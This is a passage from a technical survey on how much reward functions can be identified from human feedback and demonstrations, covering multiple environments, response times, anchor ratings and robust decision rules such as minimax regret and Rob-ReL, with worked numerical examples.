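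Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any group, which protects small groups but still requires comparing the sizes of different groups' losses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each option to appear in rough proportion to the share of people who rank it first. This ignores how strongly people prefer an option and how they rank the others, so it needs no common scale of utility.

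Pairwise data limit how many raters can rank each option first, though they don't generally determine the exact number. If raters make no mistakes, the share who rank A first can't exceed A's lowest share of the vote against any alternative. In the earlier table, the limits are 60 per cent for A, 40 per cent for B and zero for C. These add up to 100 per cent, so here they are the exact shares. Kim and colleagues set each option's probability in proportion to its limit, so their method would show A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent.

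They prove that no rule can both guarantee a share to every group's favourite and always choose an option that beats every other by majority. In their test on 1,297 rankings of 20 films, a standard pooled fit recommended films that people preferred to a random one 78 per cent of the time, but it never recommended some people's favourites. The proportional rule gave every favourite at least 49 per cent of its proportional share, on average across trials, but people preferred its recommendations to a random film only 60 per cent of the time. Choosing between the two rules would require a judgement about fairness even with more data.

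Sometimes a developer can avoid that judgement. If a chatbot can find out whether students need financial aid, it can mention the Pell Grant only to those who do. Tailoring answers this way doesn't work for decisions that affect other people, such as whether to explain how to make a weapon, because the people at risk aren't the ones asking.

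## Data that narrow the set of possible rewards

In the engine problem, watching an optimal manager on the usual route showed only that the replacement cost c lies between −1 and 1.11. The same manager's choices in the last two periods before the company scraps the bus narrow this range. With one period left, keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2 and replacing it earns −c. The manager keeps it, so c is at least −0.2. With two periods left, replacing the engine and keeping the new one returns 0.9 − c, while keeping the old one twice returns 0.38. The manager replaces it, so c is at most 0.52.

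The true cost is 0.50. The same bounds follow from the manager's most common choices if we assume only that the manager takes the better action at least half the time. But using new data usually requires a new assumption. Here, we assume that the manager knows the end is coming and still has the same rewards.

### Demonstrations in several environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh let the analyst choose the environments in which the person acts. If the person acts optimally and their reward depends only on the state, the analyst can find the reward to any precision, up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size divided by the permitted error.

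So few environments are enough because each one can halve the range of possible rewards for a state, much as gambles did for a response in an earlier section. In each environment, one action leads to that state, and another leads to the best state with probability p and the worst otherwise. In a simple maze, chosen environments gave much better results than a single one. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) also uses several tasks, and aims to choose well in new ones.

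Analysts can rarely change a person's environment at will. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao and colleagues study what can be learned from behaviour in two given environments when people share a reward function and follow maximum causal entropy with a known temperature. A record of behaviour in one environment leaves one free number per state. With records from both, the two sets of free numbers must produce the same reward. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can give identical results, leaving aside constant potentials.

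Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, write the matrices

(I − γ₁P¹ₐ, I − γ₂P²ₐ)

side by side, where the numbers 1 and 2 mark the two environments, and stack the results for all actions. With n states there are 2n unknown values, one for each state in each environment. The two records determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it supplies 2n − 1 independent constraints.

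The engine problem passes the test if the analyst sees both the usual route and the rough one. A low-mileage engine that the manager keeps reaches high mileage 50 per cent of the time on the usual route and 90 per cent of the time on the rough one. If high mileage has a potential of k, shaping averaged over next states adds 0.45k to the reward for keeping a low-mileage engine on the usual route and 0.81k on the rough one. The other adjustments are the same on both routes, so the rewards for the two routes agree only if k is zero.

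Data from two routes can fail to identify the manager's rewards once there are three mileage bands. If low-mileage engines can wear to medium and medium-mileage ones to high, and the second route changes only how fast low-mileage engines wear, the stacked matrix has rank 4 instead of the required 5. Adding a potential of 5 at high mileage raises the reward for keeping a medium-mileage engine by 2.25, lowers the reward for keeping a high-mileage engine by 0.5 and lowers the reward for replacing it by 5. These changes are the same on both routes and don't affect the manager's behaviour on either. Data from a third route where medium-mileage engines wear faster would distinguish the original rewards from the changed ones. So would data from a second manager with the same rewards and a different, known discount factor, even on the usual route.

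Sometimes no number of environments is enough to determine the reward. If a reward depends on the weather, which the manager can't influence, adding 10 to every reward on rainy days changes no decision in any climate. Rolland and colleagues prove that variables the decision-maker can't influence always leave the reward undetermined unless the analyst restricts its form.

However, the analyst may not need the exact reward. In a simulated grid with wind, records from four wind patterns left the reward ambiguous but were enough to plan correctly for new patterns. In a model of company investment with 400 states, the matrix for two environments had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the records were still enough to predict behaviour in a third environment. When Rolland and colleagues assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the same two environments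 were enough to identify it exactly. All their demonstrators were simulated.

These results have two weaknesses. First, they are sensitive to error when the environments are similar. If the second route raised the chance of wear from 50 to only 51 per cent, the difference that reveals k would be 0.009k instead of 0.36k, so the same error in the estimated behaviour would distort k 40 times as much. Second, they assume that rewards depend only on the state and action. Without this assumption, potential shaping goes undetected however the transitions change, although shaping doesn't affect which policy is best if the discount factor stays the same.

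### Decisions under uncertainty

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that a doctor's decisions in doubtful cases reveal how the doctor weighs treating a healthy patient against failing to treat a heart attack. Treating patients who are certainly having a heart attack, and not treating those who are certainly well, reveals nothing about this trade-off. The data are yes-or-no decisions, each paired with the probability q that treatment was right, given what the doctor saw.

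Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has probability q of having a heart attack. Needless treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. The expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating, so an optimal doctor treats when q is at least c. If the doctor treats patients whose q is 20 per cent but not those whose q is 15 per cent, c lies between those figures, and a missed heart attack is between 4 and 5.7 times as bad as needless treatment. If every patient's q were 0 or 1, the doctor's decisions would be consistent with any c between 0 and 1.

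The number of decisions needed to find c to within ε is proportional to 1 / (pε), where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. With patients spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 370 decisions give a 95 per cent chance of finding c to within 0.01. If cases near the threshold were a tenth as common, it would take about 3,700.

Laidlaw and Russell also allow for a doctor who isn't optimal but chooses the best rule from a limited set, for instance because they ignore some information. Suppose two patients have the same symptoms, which on average mean a 25 per cent risk, but family history raises the risk to 40 per cent for one and lowers it to 10 per cent for the other. If a doctor who ignores family history treats both, an analyst who assumes the doctor used it would infer that c is at most 0.10, when it could be as high as 0.25. An analyst who doesn't know what the doctor ignores can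 still recover c if the possible rules satisfy a smoothness condition.

This relaxes optimal choice less than a suboptimality bound does, because the doctor still has to apply the limited rule perfectly. It is also enough to assume that doctors at each level of risk make the better decision at least half the time, since the point where the majority switches then reveals c, as in maximum score. Both versions require the doctor's probabilities to be right. A doctor who means to treat at a 40 per cent risk, but mistakes a 20 per cent risk for 40 per cent, will appear to have a threshold of 20 per cent. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves open how well real doctors' decisions fit these assumptions.

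### Response times

People tend to answer faster when the difference between two options is large, as they did in the tilted-bar experiment from an earlier section.

The usual theory of response times is the drift-diffusion model. In its simplest form, evidence builds up with random noise at an average rate v, and the person answers when the total reaches a in favour of either option. The log-odds of choosing the better option are 2av, and the average time is (a / v) tanh(av). Choices alone reveal only the product of v and a, so they cannot distinguish a small difference judged carefully (low v, high a) from a large one judged carelessly (high v, low a). Response times make it possible to estimate v and a separately. If two questions both produce a 73 per cent majority but one takes four times as long on average, its v is half as large.

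Calculating the strength of a preference from response time requires another exact formula, and reading speed or a distraction can make the result wrong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that faster answers mean stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as one rater's answers. The order of the response times then gives the order of the reward differences. If a rater chooses A over C quickly and A over B slowly, B must be better than C, even though nobody compared them.

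Such an ordering can settle a choice that majorities leave open. In the earlier accuracy and readability example, two majorities showed only that the weight w on readability is between 0.5 and 1. The reward difference was 1 − w in the first question and 2w − 1 in the second. If raters answer the second question faster, 2w − 1 is the larger difference, so w is above 2/3 and (0, 3) is better than (2, 0). Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that a full ranking of reward differences can determine the reward up to an additive constant and a scale factor.

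The training method sorts the comparisons in each group by speed, adds a dummy item with a score of 0 at the bottom, and fits reward differences s to the ranking. The probability that a comparison comes next is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over the items not yet ranked. With one comparison in the group, this is σ(s), the Bradley-Terry formula. The assumption about time is weak, but the fit still uses a particular model of noise.

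With simulated response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. Real response times from MultiPref, a dataset with answers from 227 crowdworkers, didn't help, perhaps because they included the time spent rating the strength of the preference and writing a justification. Agreement among the four raters of each pair worked better, raising accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. That benchmark tests which response the model ranks higher, so the gain isn't evidence that the inferred differences are the right size.

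### Anchor questions

Comparing two answers to the same prompt doesn't show whether both are good or both are terrible. With anchor questions, raters judge one response at a time, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is at least good.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two such thresholds to separate a response's average reward from its spread. They assume that the reward of each response follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every comparison probability unchanged. With thresholds t₁ < t₂, let z₁ and z₂ be the points where the cumulative normal curve equals the shares of answers above each threshold. Then

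s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the rewards that raters assign to a response are normally distributed, on a scale where "acceptable" is 0 and "good" is 1. If 60 per cent of raters find a response at least acceptable and 40 per cent find it good, its mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.97. If the figures are 98 and 2 per cent, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is only 0.24. Raters asked to compare the two responses would split evenly, but a cautious developer would choose the second.

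The precision comes from assuming a normal distribution. If each rater's reward could follow any distribution between −1 and 2, the same answers would show only that each mean lies between 0 and 1. Thresholds every 0.25 would narrow that range to a width of 0.25. Even then, "good" has to mean the same thing to every rater and for every prompt, and absolute judgements have to express the same reward as comparisons. Rastogi and colleagues found that ratings and direct comparisons differ, which makes the second condition doubtful.

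In one test, Fang and colleagues trained a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons. Its accuracy on a benchmark was 79.4 per cent with Bradley-Terry, 78.7 with means and spreads but no anchors, and 79.9 to 83.8 with anchors. With MultiPref data and one source of anchors, accuracy rose from 71.7 to 80.4 per cent on the same benchmark but fell from 59.3 to 58.2 on another. The researchers took the anchor labels from existing reward models and AI judges rather than from humans, so part of the improvement may come from copying a better judge.

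### Changing how raters answer

An analyst can also try to make raters fit the model. The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues revised in April 2026, used a game about driving a delivery vehicle round a grid. Everyone first learned the rewards, and then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers tried three interventions:

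- displaying each route's partial return (its summed reward) or its regret
- training people to calculate one of these and to judge by it
- changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or about decision-making.

The first is only a proof of concept because it requires the true rewards. In the table, "random outcomes" refers to a version where tunnels send the vehicle to random places. In that version, regret differs from a third measure, the change in expected return, which reflects luck as well as the quality of decisions.

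| Intervention | Intended basis for judging | People (intervention / control) | Did answers fit it better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
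| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, random outcomes | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

The last column is based on the researchers' reading of performance curves rather than a statistical test. They suspect that regret training failed to carry over because calculating regret tired people out, and because untrained people already judged largely by regret. Question wording is easy to change, but its effects are hard to predict. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour change in expected return, but it significantly shifted answers towards regret.

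The conclusions don't depend entirely on a logistic curve. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also counted how often people chose the route with the better partial return or regret, and the display and training results were similar.

Raters trained to follow a formula may stop expressing what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that their interventions change how people use their rewards to form preferences, without changing the rewards themselves. They also cite their full results to reject the suggestion that the interventions merely taught people more about the game's rewards. But the experimenters had assigned those rewards, so the study couldn't test whether training would suppress values that raters already held and the formula left out.

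The method may be safer if analysts ask raters both which choice had the better immediate outcome and which was the better decision. In the engine problem, raters could choose keeping a high-mileage engine for the first question and replacing it for the second. An analyst with both answers would be less likely to mistake the long-term advantage of a new engine for an immediate reward.

### What each source adds

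Earlier sections covered tasks with known rewards, which help reveal how a person plans, and choices among three or more options, which can separate disagreement from indifference. The table compares the sources in this section.

| Source | Ambiguity it can reduce | Main new assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several environments | Shaping and unknown trade-offs between states | The reward stays the same, and the analyst knows the transitions and discount factors | Proofs and simulations |
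| Uncertain decisions | The relative cost of two mistakes | The person judges the probabilities correctly | Proofs |
| Response times | The relative sizes of reward differences | Faster means stronger within each group | Gains in simulation; none with real times on MultiPref |
| Anchor questions | The level of a reward and its spread | Thresholds mean the same thing throughout | Proofs and tests with automated labels |
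| Interventions on raters | Whether raters judge rewards or decisions | The intervention leaves the reward unchanged | Small human experiments with assigned rewards |

Slow answers, cautious treatment decisions and verdicts of "good" are all further examples of behaviour, so none of these sources rules out a reversed reward without a normative assumption.

These sources also don't correct a mistake that raters make every time, such as overlooking a dangerous dose, and by themselves they don't reveal the reward for an event that raters can't see.

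The units for comparing different people's rewards must also still be chosen by convention. Two raters may both call a response "good" even though one is mildly pleased and the other's livelihood depends on it.

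## Choosing an action when many rewards remain possible

Sometimes the available data leave more than one reward possible, and a developer still has to choose an action. In the accuracy and readability example, raters' majorities showed only that an answer's reward is x₁ + w·x₂, with w between 0.5 and 1. An answer with features (2, 0) is therefore worth 2, and one with features (0, 3) is worth between 1.5 and 3. To choose between them, the developer needs a rule for making decisions with a set of possible rewards.

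### Optimising one of the possible rewards

The usual practice is to fit one reward function and optimise it as if it were the true one. But every w from 0.5 to 1 fits the majorities equally well. Optimising with w = 0.6 selects (2, 0), while w = 0.7 selects (0, 3), so the decision depends on how the fitting algorithm breaks ties. If the algorithm returns 0.6 and the true value is 1, the developer gets a reward of 2 instead of 3 and cannot detect the loss from the fitted reward.

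According to Lazzati and Metelli, the practice caused little trouble while researchers only wanted to imitate an expert in the same environment. Problems appeared when they used the fitted rewards elsewhere. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver may even return a constant reward.

The remedy mentioned earlier is to choose the feasible reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy. In the example of the person who picks A 70 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C never, the suboptimality bound is 0.1. With random choice as the baseline, the method selects rewards of 1 for A, 2/3 for B and 0 for C. A machine would then pick A, which is nearly optimal under every feasible reward. But the data don't support the score of 0 for C, because C could still be the best of the three.

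### Worst-case reward, worst-case regret and averages

Write J(π, r) for the expected return of policy π under reward r, and J*(r) for the highest return any policy can achieve under r. There are three common ways to choose a policy when r could be anything in the feasible set:

- Best worst-case reward (maximin): maximise the smallest J(π, r) over the set.
- Smallest worst-case regret (minimax regret): minimise the largest J*(r) − J(π, r) over the set.
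- Best average: choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over rewards, and maximise the average of J(π, r) given the data.

They disagree about the two answers.

| Answer | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 1 | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret | Average, uniform prior on w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 3) | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

Maximin favours (2, 0), while the other two rules favour (0, 3). Maximin uses only the values at w = 0.5, where (0, 3) is worth least, even though it is worth just 0.5 less than (2, 0) there. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret because it penalises a policy under a given reward only if some other policy would have done better. Regret also limits how much better an alternative could be. If a policy's worst-case regret is 0.5, no other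 policy can beat it by more than 0.5, whichever reward in the set is true.

Choosing randomly between the options can reduce the worst-case regret further. If the model gives (0, 3) two thirds of the time, its expected regret is 1/3 at both ends of the range. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) notes that minimax-regret policies often randomise in this way.

All three rules depend on how the analyst sets the scale. The majorities restrict only the ratio between the two weights, so we could equally well fix the weight on readability at 1 and let the weight on accuracy, v, range from 1 to 2. Then (2, 0) is worth between 2 and 4, and (0, 3) is always worth 3. Maximin now favours (0, 3), while both answers have a worst-case regret of 1 and, with a uniform prior on v, an average value of 3. The raters' preferences haven't changed, but the new scale multiplies each candidate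 reward function by a different factor. The same difficulty arose in comparing different people's utilities.

Maximin also depends on where we set zero for each reward function, which comparisons don't reveal. If we score every answer relative to (0, 3), that answer always gets 0 and (2, 0) gets between −1 and 0.5, so maximin favours (0, 3). If we score relative to (2, 0), it favours (2, 0). *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* treats maximising the worst-case gain over a baseline as a separate rule. With two options, this rule keeps the baseline whenever the data don't settle which option is better. Regret doesn't depend on the choice of zero, because it is the difference between two answers' rewards under the same reward function, and shifting both by the same amount leaves that difference unchanged.

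### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. The analyst starts with a prior p(r), assumes that the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula, and updates:

p(r | data) ∝ p(r) × Π π_r(a | s),

where π_r is the policy that the formula predicts under r and the product runs over the recorded choices. The policy to choose is the one with the smallest expected loss under the updated probabilities.

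Because return is a weighted sum of rewards, a policy's average return over many reward functions equals its return under the mean reward function. The analyst therefore only needs to compute that mean and plan with it. In the example, the mean w is 0.75.

The data can't correct every part of the prior. Two rewards that predict the same behaviour have the same likelihood, so their relative probability stays the same as in the prior, however many demonstrations are collected. The method also needs an exact formula for how probable the recorded choices are under each reward. A suboptimality bound isn't enough, because it only determines which rewards are possible.

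An analyst without such a formula can put a prior directly on the feasible set. Even with a uniform prior, the advice can depend on whether the prior is uniform on w or on v, as shown above. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that a uniform prior over rewards can also make some policies more probable than others. For example, suppose somebody can go home or to either of two stalls at a market, and the three rewards are independent draws from the same uniform distribution. Each destination is best a third of the time, so an optimal person goes to the market two thirds of the time.

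Under a prior that gives every relevant policy equal weight in the demonstrator's environment, the mean of the feasible rewards, called the centroid, can be calculated with a formula. If the demonstrator is optimal and has a deterministic policy, then in the states it visits the centroid is, after rescaling, 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for any other. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator that can reach every state, the centroid is log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s.

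Both appeared in earlier sections as odd explanations of behaviour, the first as Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for following a habit. Averaging over everything the manager might want therefore produces a reward for acting like the manager. This is harmless on the usual route. But one period before the company scraps the bus, a machine following this reward would replace a high-mileage engine, even though keeping it would be better.

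Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. They moved the learner to a grid in which the arrow actions had the opposite effect, and the learner, using the centroids, repeated the demonstrator's actions where possible. Repeating them makes sense if the demonstrator cared about the actions themselves, but not if they cared about where the actions led. Lazzati and Metelli describe their prior as a mathematical tool and don't claim that real rewards follow it. It weights policies more evenly than the uniform prior does, but equal weighting is still an assumption.

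### Matching the feedback to its use

In their robust framework, Lazzati and Metelli use no prior. Each piece of feedback is a constraint on the reward, as the first section explained. The new ingredient is the intended use, which consists of a set of things the analyst could choose and a loss L(r, x), the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward. The robust choice minimises the largest loss over the feasible set. They call the loss that remains,

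I = min over x of max over r of L(r, x),

the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use. When the use is planning, the loss is regret and the rule is minimax regret. The table applies the framework to the two majorities.

| Use | Loss | Robust choice | Uninformativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of the two answers | Regret | (0, 3) | 0.5 |
| Estimate how much better (0, 3) is than (2, 0) | Distance from 3w − 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
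| Estimate w | Distance from w | 0.75 | 0.25 |

This is more forgiving than Skalse and colleagues' test for harmless ambiguity, which requires every feasible reward to lead to the same decision. Suppose three actions have rewards of either 1, 0 and 0 or 0.9, 1 and 0. The best action differs, so the test fails, but taking the first action never loses more than 0.1. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest mixing the first two actions equally, but that would lose 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action ten times in eleven and loses about 0.09.)

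### The best reward to report may be impossible

Lazzati and Metelli show that when an analyst has to hand over a reward function for somebody else to optimise, choosing one from the feasible set can be a mistake.

Suppose a host knows that a guest loves either fish or meat and doesn't enjoy the other at all, but doesn't know which one the guest loves. The host also knows that the guest would moderately enjoy vegetable pie in either case.

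| Candidate reward | Fish | Meat | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest loves fish | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Guest loves meat | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A cook who receives the first reward will serve fish, which loses 1 if the second reward is true. A cook who receives a reward that ranks pie first will serve pie, which loses only 0.5 whichever reward is true. No feasible reward ranks pie first, and neither does any weighted average of the two, so the best reward to report is one that the host knows to be false.

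How much the robust choice helps depends on what the reward is used for. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, the robust choice can at best halve the worst-case error of picking an arbitrary feasible reward. Planning has no such limit. If the feasible rewards are all those that make one known policy optimal, planning with a reward that favours only that policy incurs no loss, while an arbitrary pick could be the constant reward, which might lead to the worst available policy.

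### Rob-ReL

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one kind of use, which is estimating how much better one policy is than another under the unknown reward. It accepts demonstrations with a suboptimality bound, noiseless comparisons of trajectories and noiseless comparisons of policies. It works as follows:

1. From recorded trajectories, estimate how often each policy takes each action in each state. Explore the demonstrators' environments to estimate the transitions.
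2. Find the feasible reward that makes the difference in return as small as possible, and call that difference m. The algorithm alternates between changing the reward to lower the difference and raising the penalties on any constraints the reward violates.
3. Find the largest possible difference, M, in the same way.
4. Report (M + m) / 2 as the estimate and (M − m) / 2 as the largest possible error.

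The search is manageable because the difference in return is a weighted sum of the rewards and the feasible set is convex (any average of two feasible rewards is also feasible).

With high probability, the estimate's true error is at most the uninformativeness plus ε, and the reported worst case is within ε of the correct one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this requires a number of recorded trajectories at most proportional to S·A·H⁵ / (ε²ξ²) for S states, A actions and H steps, where ξ is the margin by which some reward satisfies every constraint. If the analyst assumes that a demonstrator is exactly optimal, no reward has such a margin, because a shortfall can't be negative. The guarantee therefore requires a suboptimality bound above zero.

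In the experiment, a simulated person called Alice valued three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task was to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left, which was truly 0.39. One demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons were consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

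The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback weren't enough to establish which policy Alice preferred. Choosing one reward arbitrarily would have hidden this. The researchers gave the algorithm the exact policies and transitions, so the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't test how well it works with limited data.

### Imitation as a game, and pessimism about samples

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's game-theoretic approach to imitation, from 2007, also optimises against a worst case. In Lazzati and Metelli's account, the learner minimises

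max over r of J(π_E, r) − J(π, r),

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and r is any reward built from known features. The comparison is with the demonstrator and not with the best policy, so perfect copying guarantees a loss of 0 whatever the true reward. This holds without any assumption about the demonstrator's competence. If the analyst also knows that the demonstrator is within ε of the best, the copy's regret is at most ε.

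The learner can sometimes guarantee an improvement over the demonstrator. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of accuracy and readability, with unknown, nonnegative weights. If the demonstrator scores 0.6 on both and another policy scores 0.7 and 0.8, the second policy is better by at least 0.1. But if higher accuracy might lower the reward, there is no such guarantee.

Pessimistic policy learning from comparisons, which Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao studied in 2023, looks similar but deals with uncertainty from limited data. It chooses a policy cautiously over a confidence set of rewards that the sample can't rule out under the assumed comparison model. As answers accumulate, the set shrinks towards the best-fitting reward, even if that model is wrong.

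A pessimistic learner that assumes Bradley-Terry is protected against sampling error, but not against a wrong behavioural model. For example, a Bradley-Terry fit wrongly ranked (0, 3) above (2, 0) for the simulated raters whose link function wasn't logistic. With enough of their answers, the pessimistic learner would make the same mistake with high confidence.

### How cautious to be

A common objection to worst-case rules is that the worst case may be absurd. If the feasible set contained both the engine manager's true rewards and their exact opposites, a machine could minimise its worst-case regret by tossing a coin at the start to decide whether to manage the engines as well or as badly as possible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that no policy does well in the worst case when the set contains enough different rewards. The sensible response is to use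 a normative assumption to exclude the reversed rewards before applying any rule.

Less extreme rules need a prior. One maximises the reward that a policy will reach with a chosen probability. With a uniform prior on w, (0, 3) is worth at least 2 with probability 2/3, so someone who requires a higher probability should choose (2, 0). *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines the reward that maximises a policy's regret with a distribution over possible rewards. Both rules require deciding how much weight to give the worst case, rather than which worst case to guard against.

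Caution can also reduce reward. Regan and Boutilier compared maximin with minimax regret on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, while a simulated user answered questions about whether a particular reward was at least a given value. Minimax regret produced policies with much lower true regret than maximin did. When the analyst also used minimax regret to choose the questions, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 answers on average. The ranges for the individual rewards still had about two thirds of their original total width, so most of the remaining uncertainty didn't matter to the decision. However, the simulated user never made mistakes, and real people would.

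Worst-case regret also requires limits on the rewards. If the feedback is consistent with arbitrarily large rewards, as with the hidden CUDA failure, worst-case regret can be infinite for every policy. Analysts often require each reward to lie between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias this introduces.

The policy with the smallest worst-case regret can also be hard to compute. Regan and Boutilier's method keeps a list of rewards and alternates between finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret on the list and adding the feasible reward under which that policy has the most regret. If the list starts with w = 0.5, the first choice is (2, 0). The second step adds w = 1, and the choice moves to (0, 3), or to the two-thirds mixture if the model may randomise. In larger problems the second step is slow because it involves a yes-or-no variable for every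 action in every state. In their tests, an approximation kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10 per cent. But even a fast algorithm needs a description of the feasible set, and Lazzati and colleagues showed that estimating the whole set can take too much data when there are many states.

If the remaining loss is too large, the analyst can collect more feedback or assume more about behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a stronger assumption reduces the loss the analyst can measure but introduces a misspecification error that the analyst can't measure. For example, assuming a shared link function led the analyst to choose (0, 3) and cut the calculated worst-case regret to zero. But choosing (0, 3) would still lose 0.2 if that assumption were wrong and w were 0.6.
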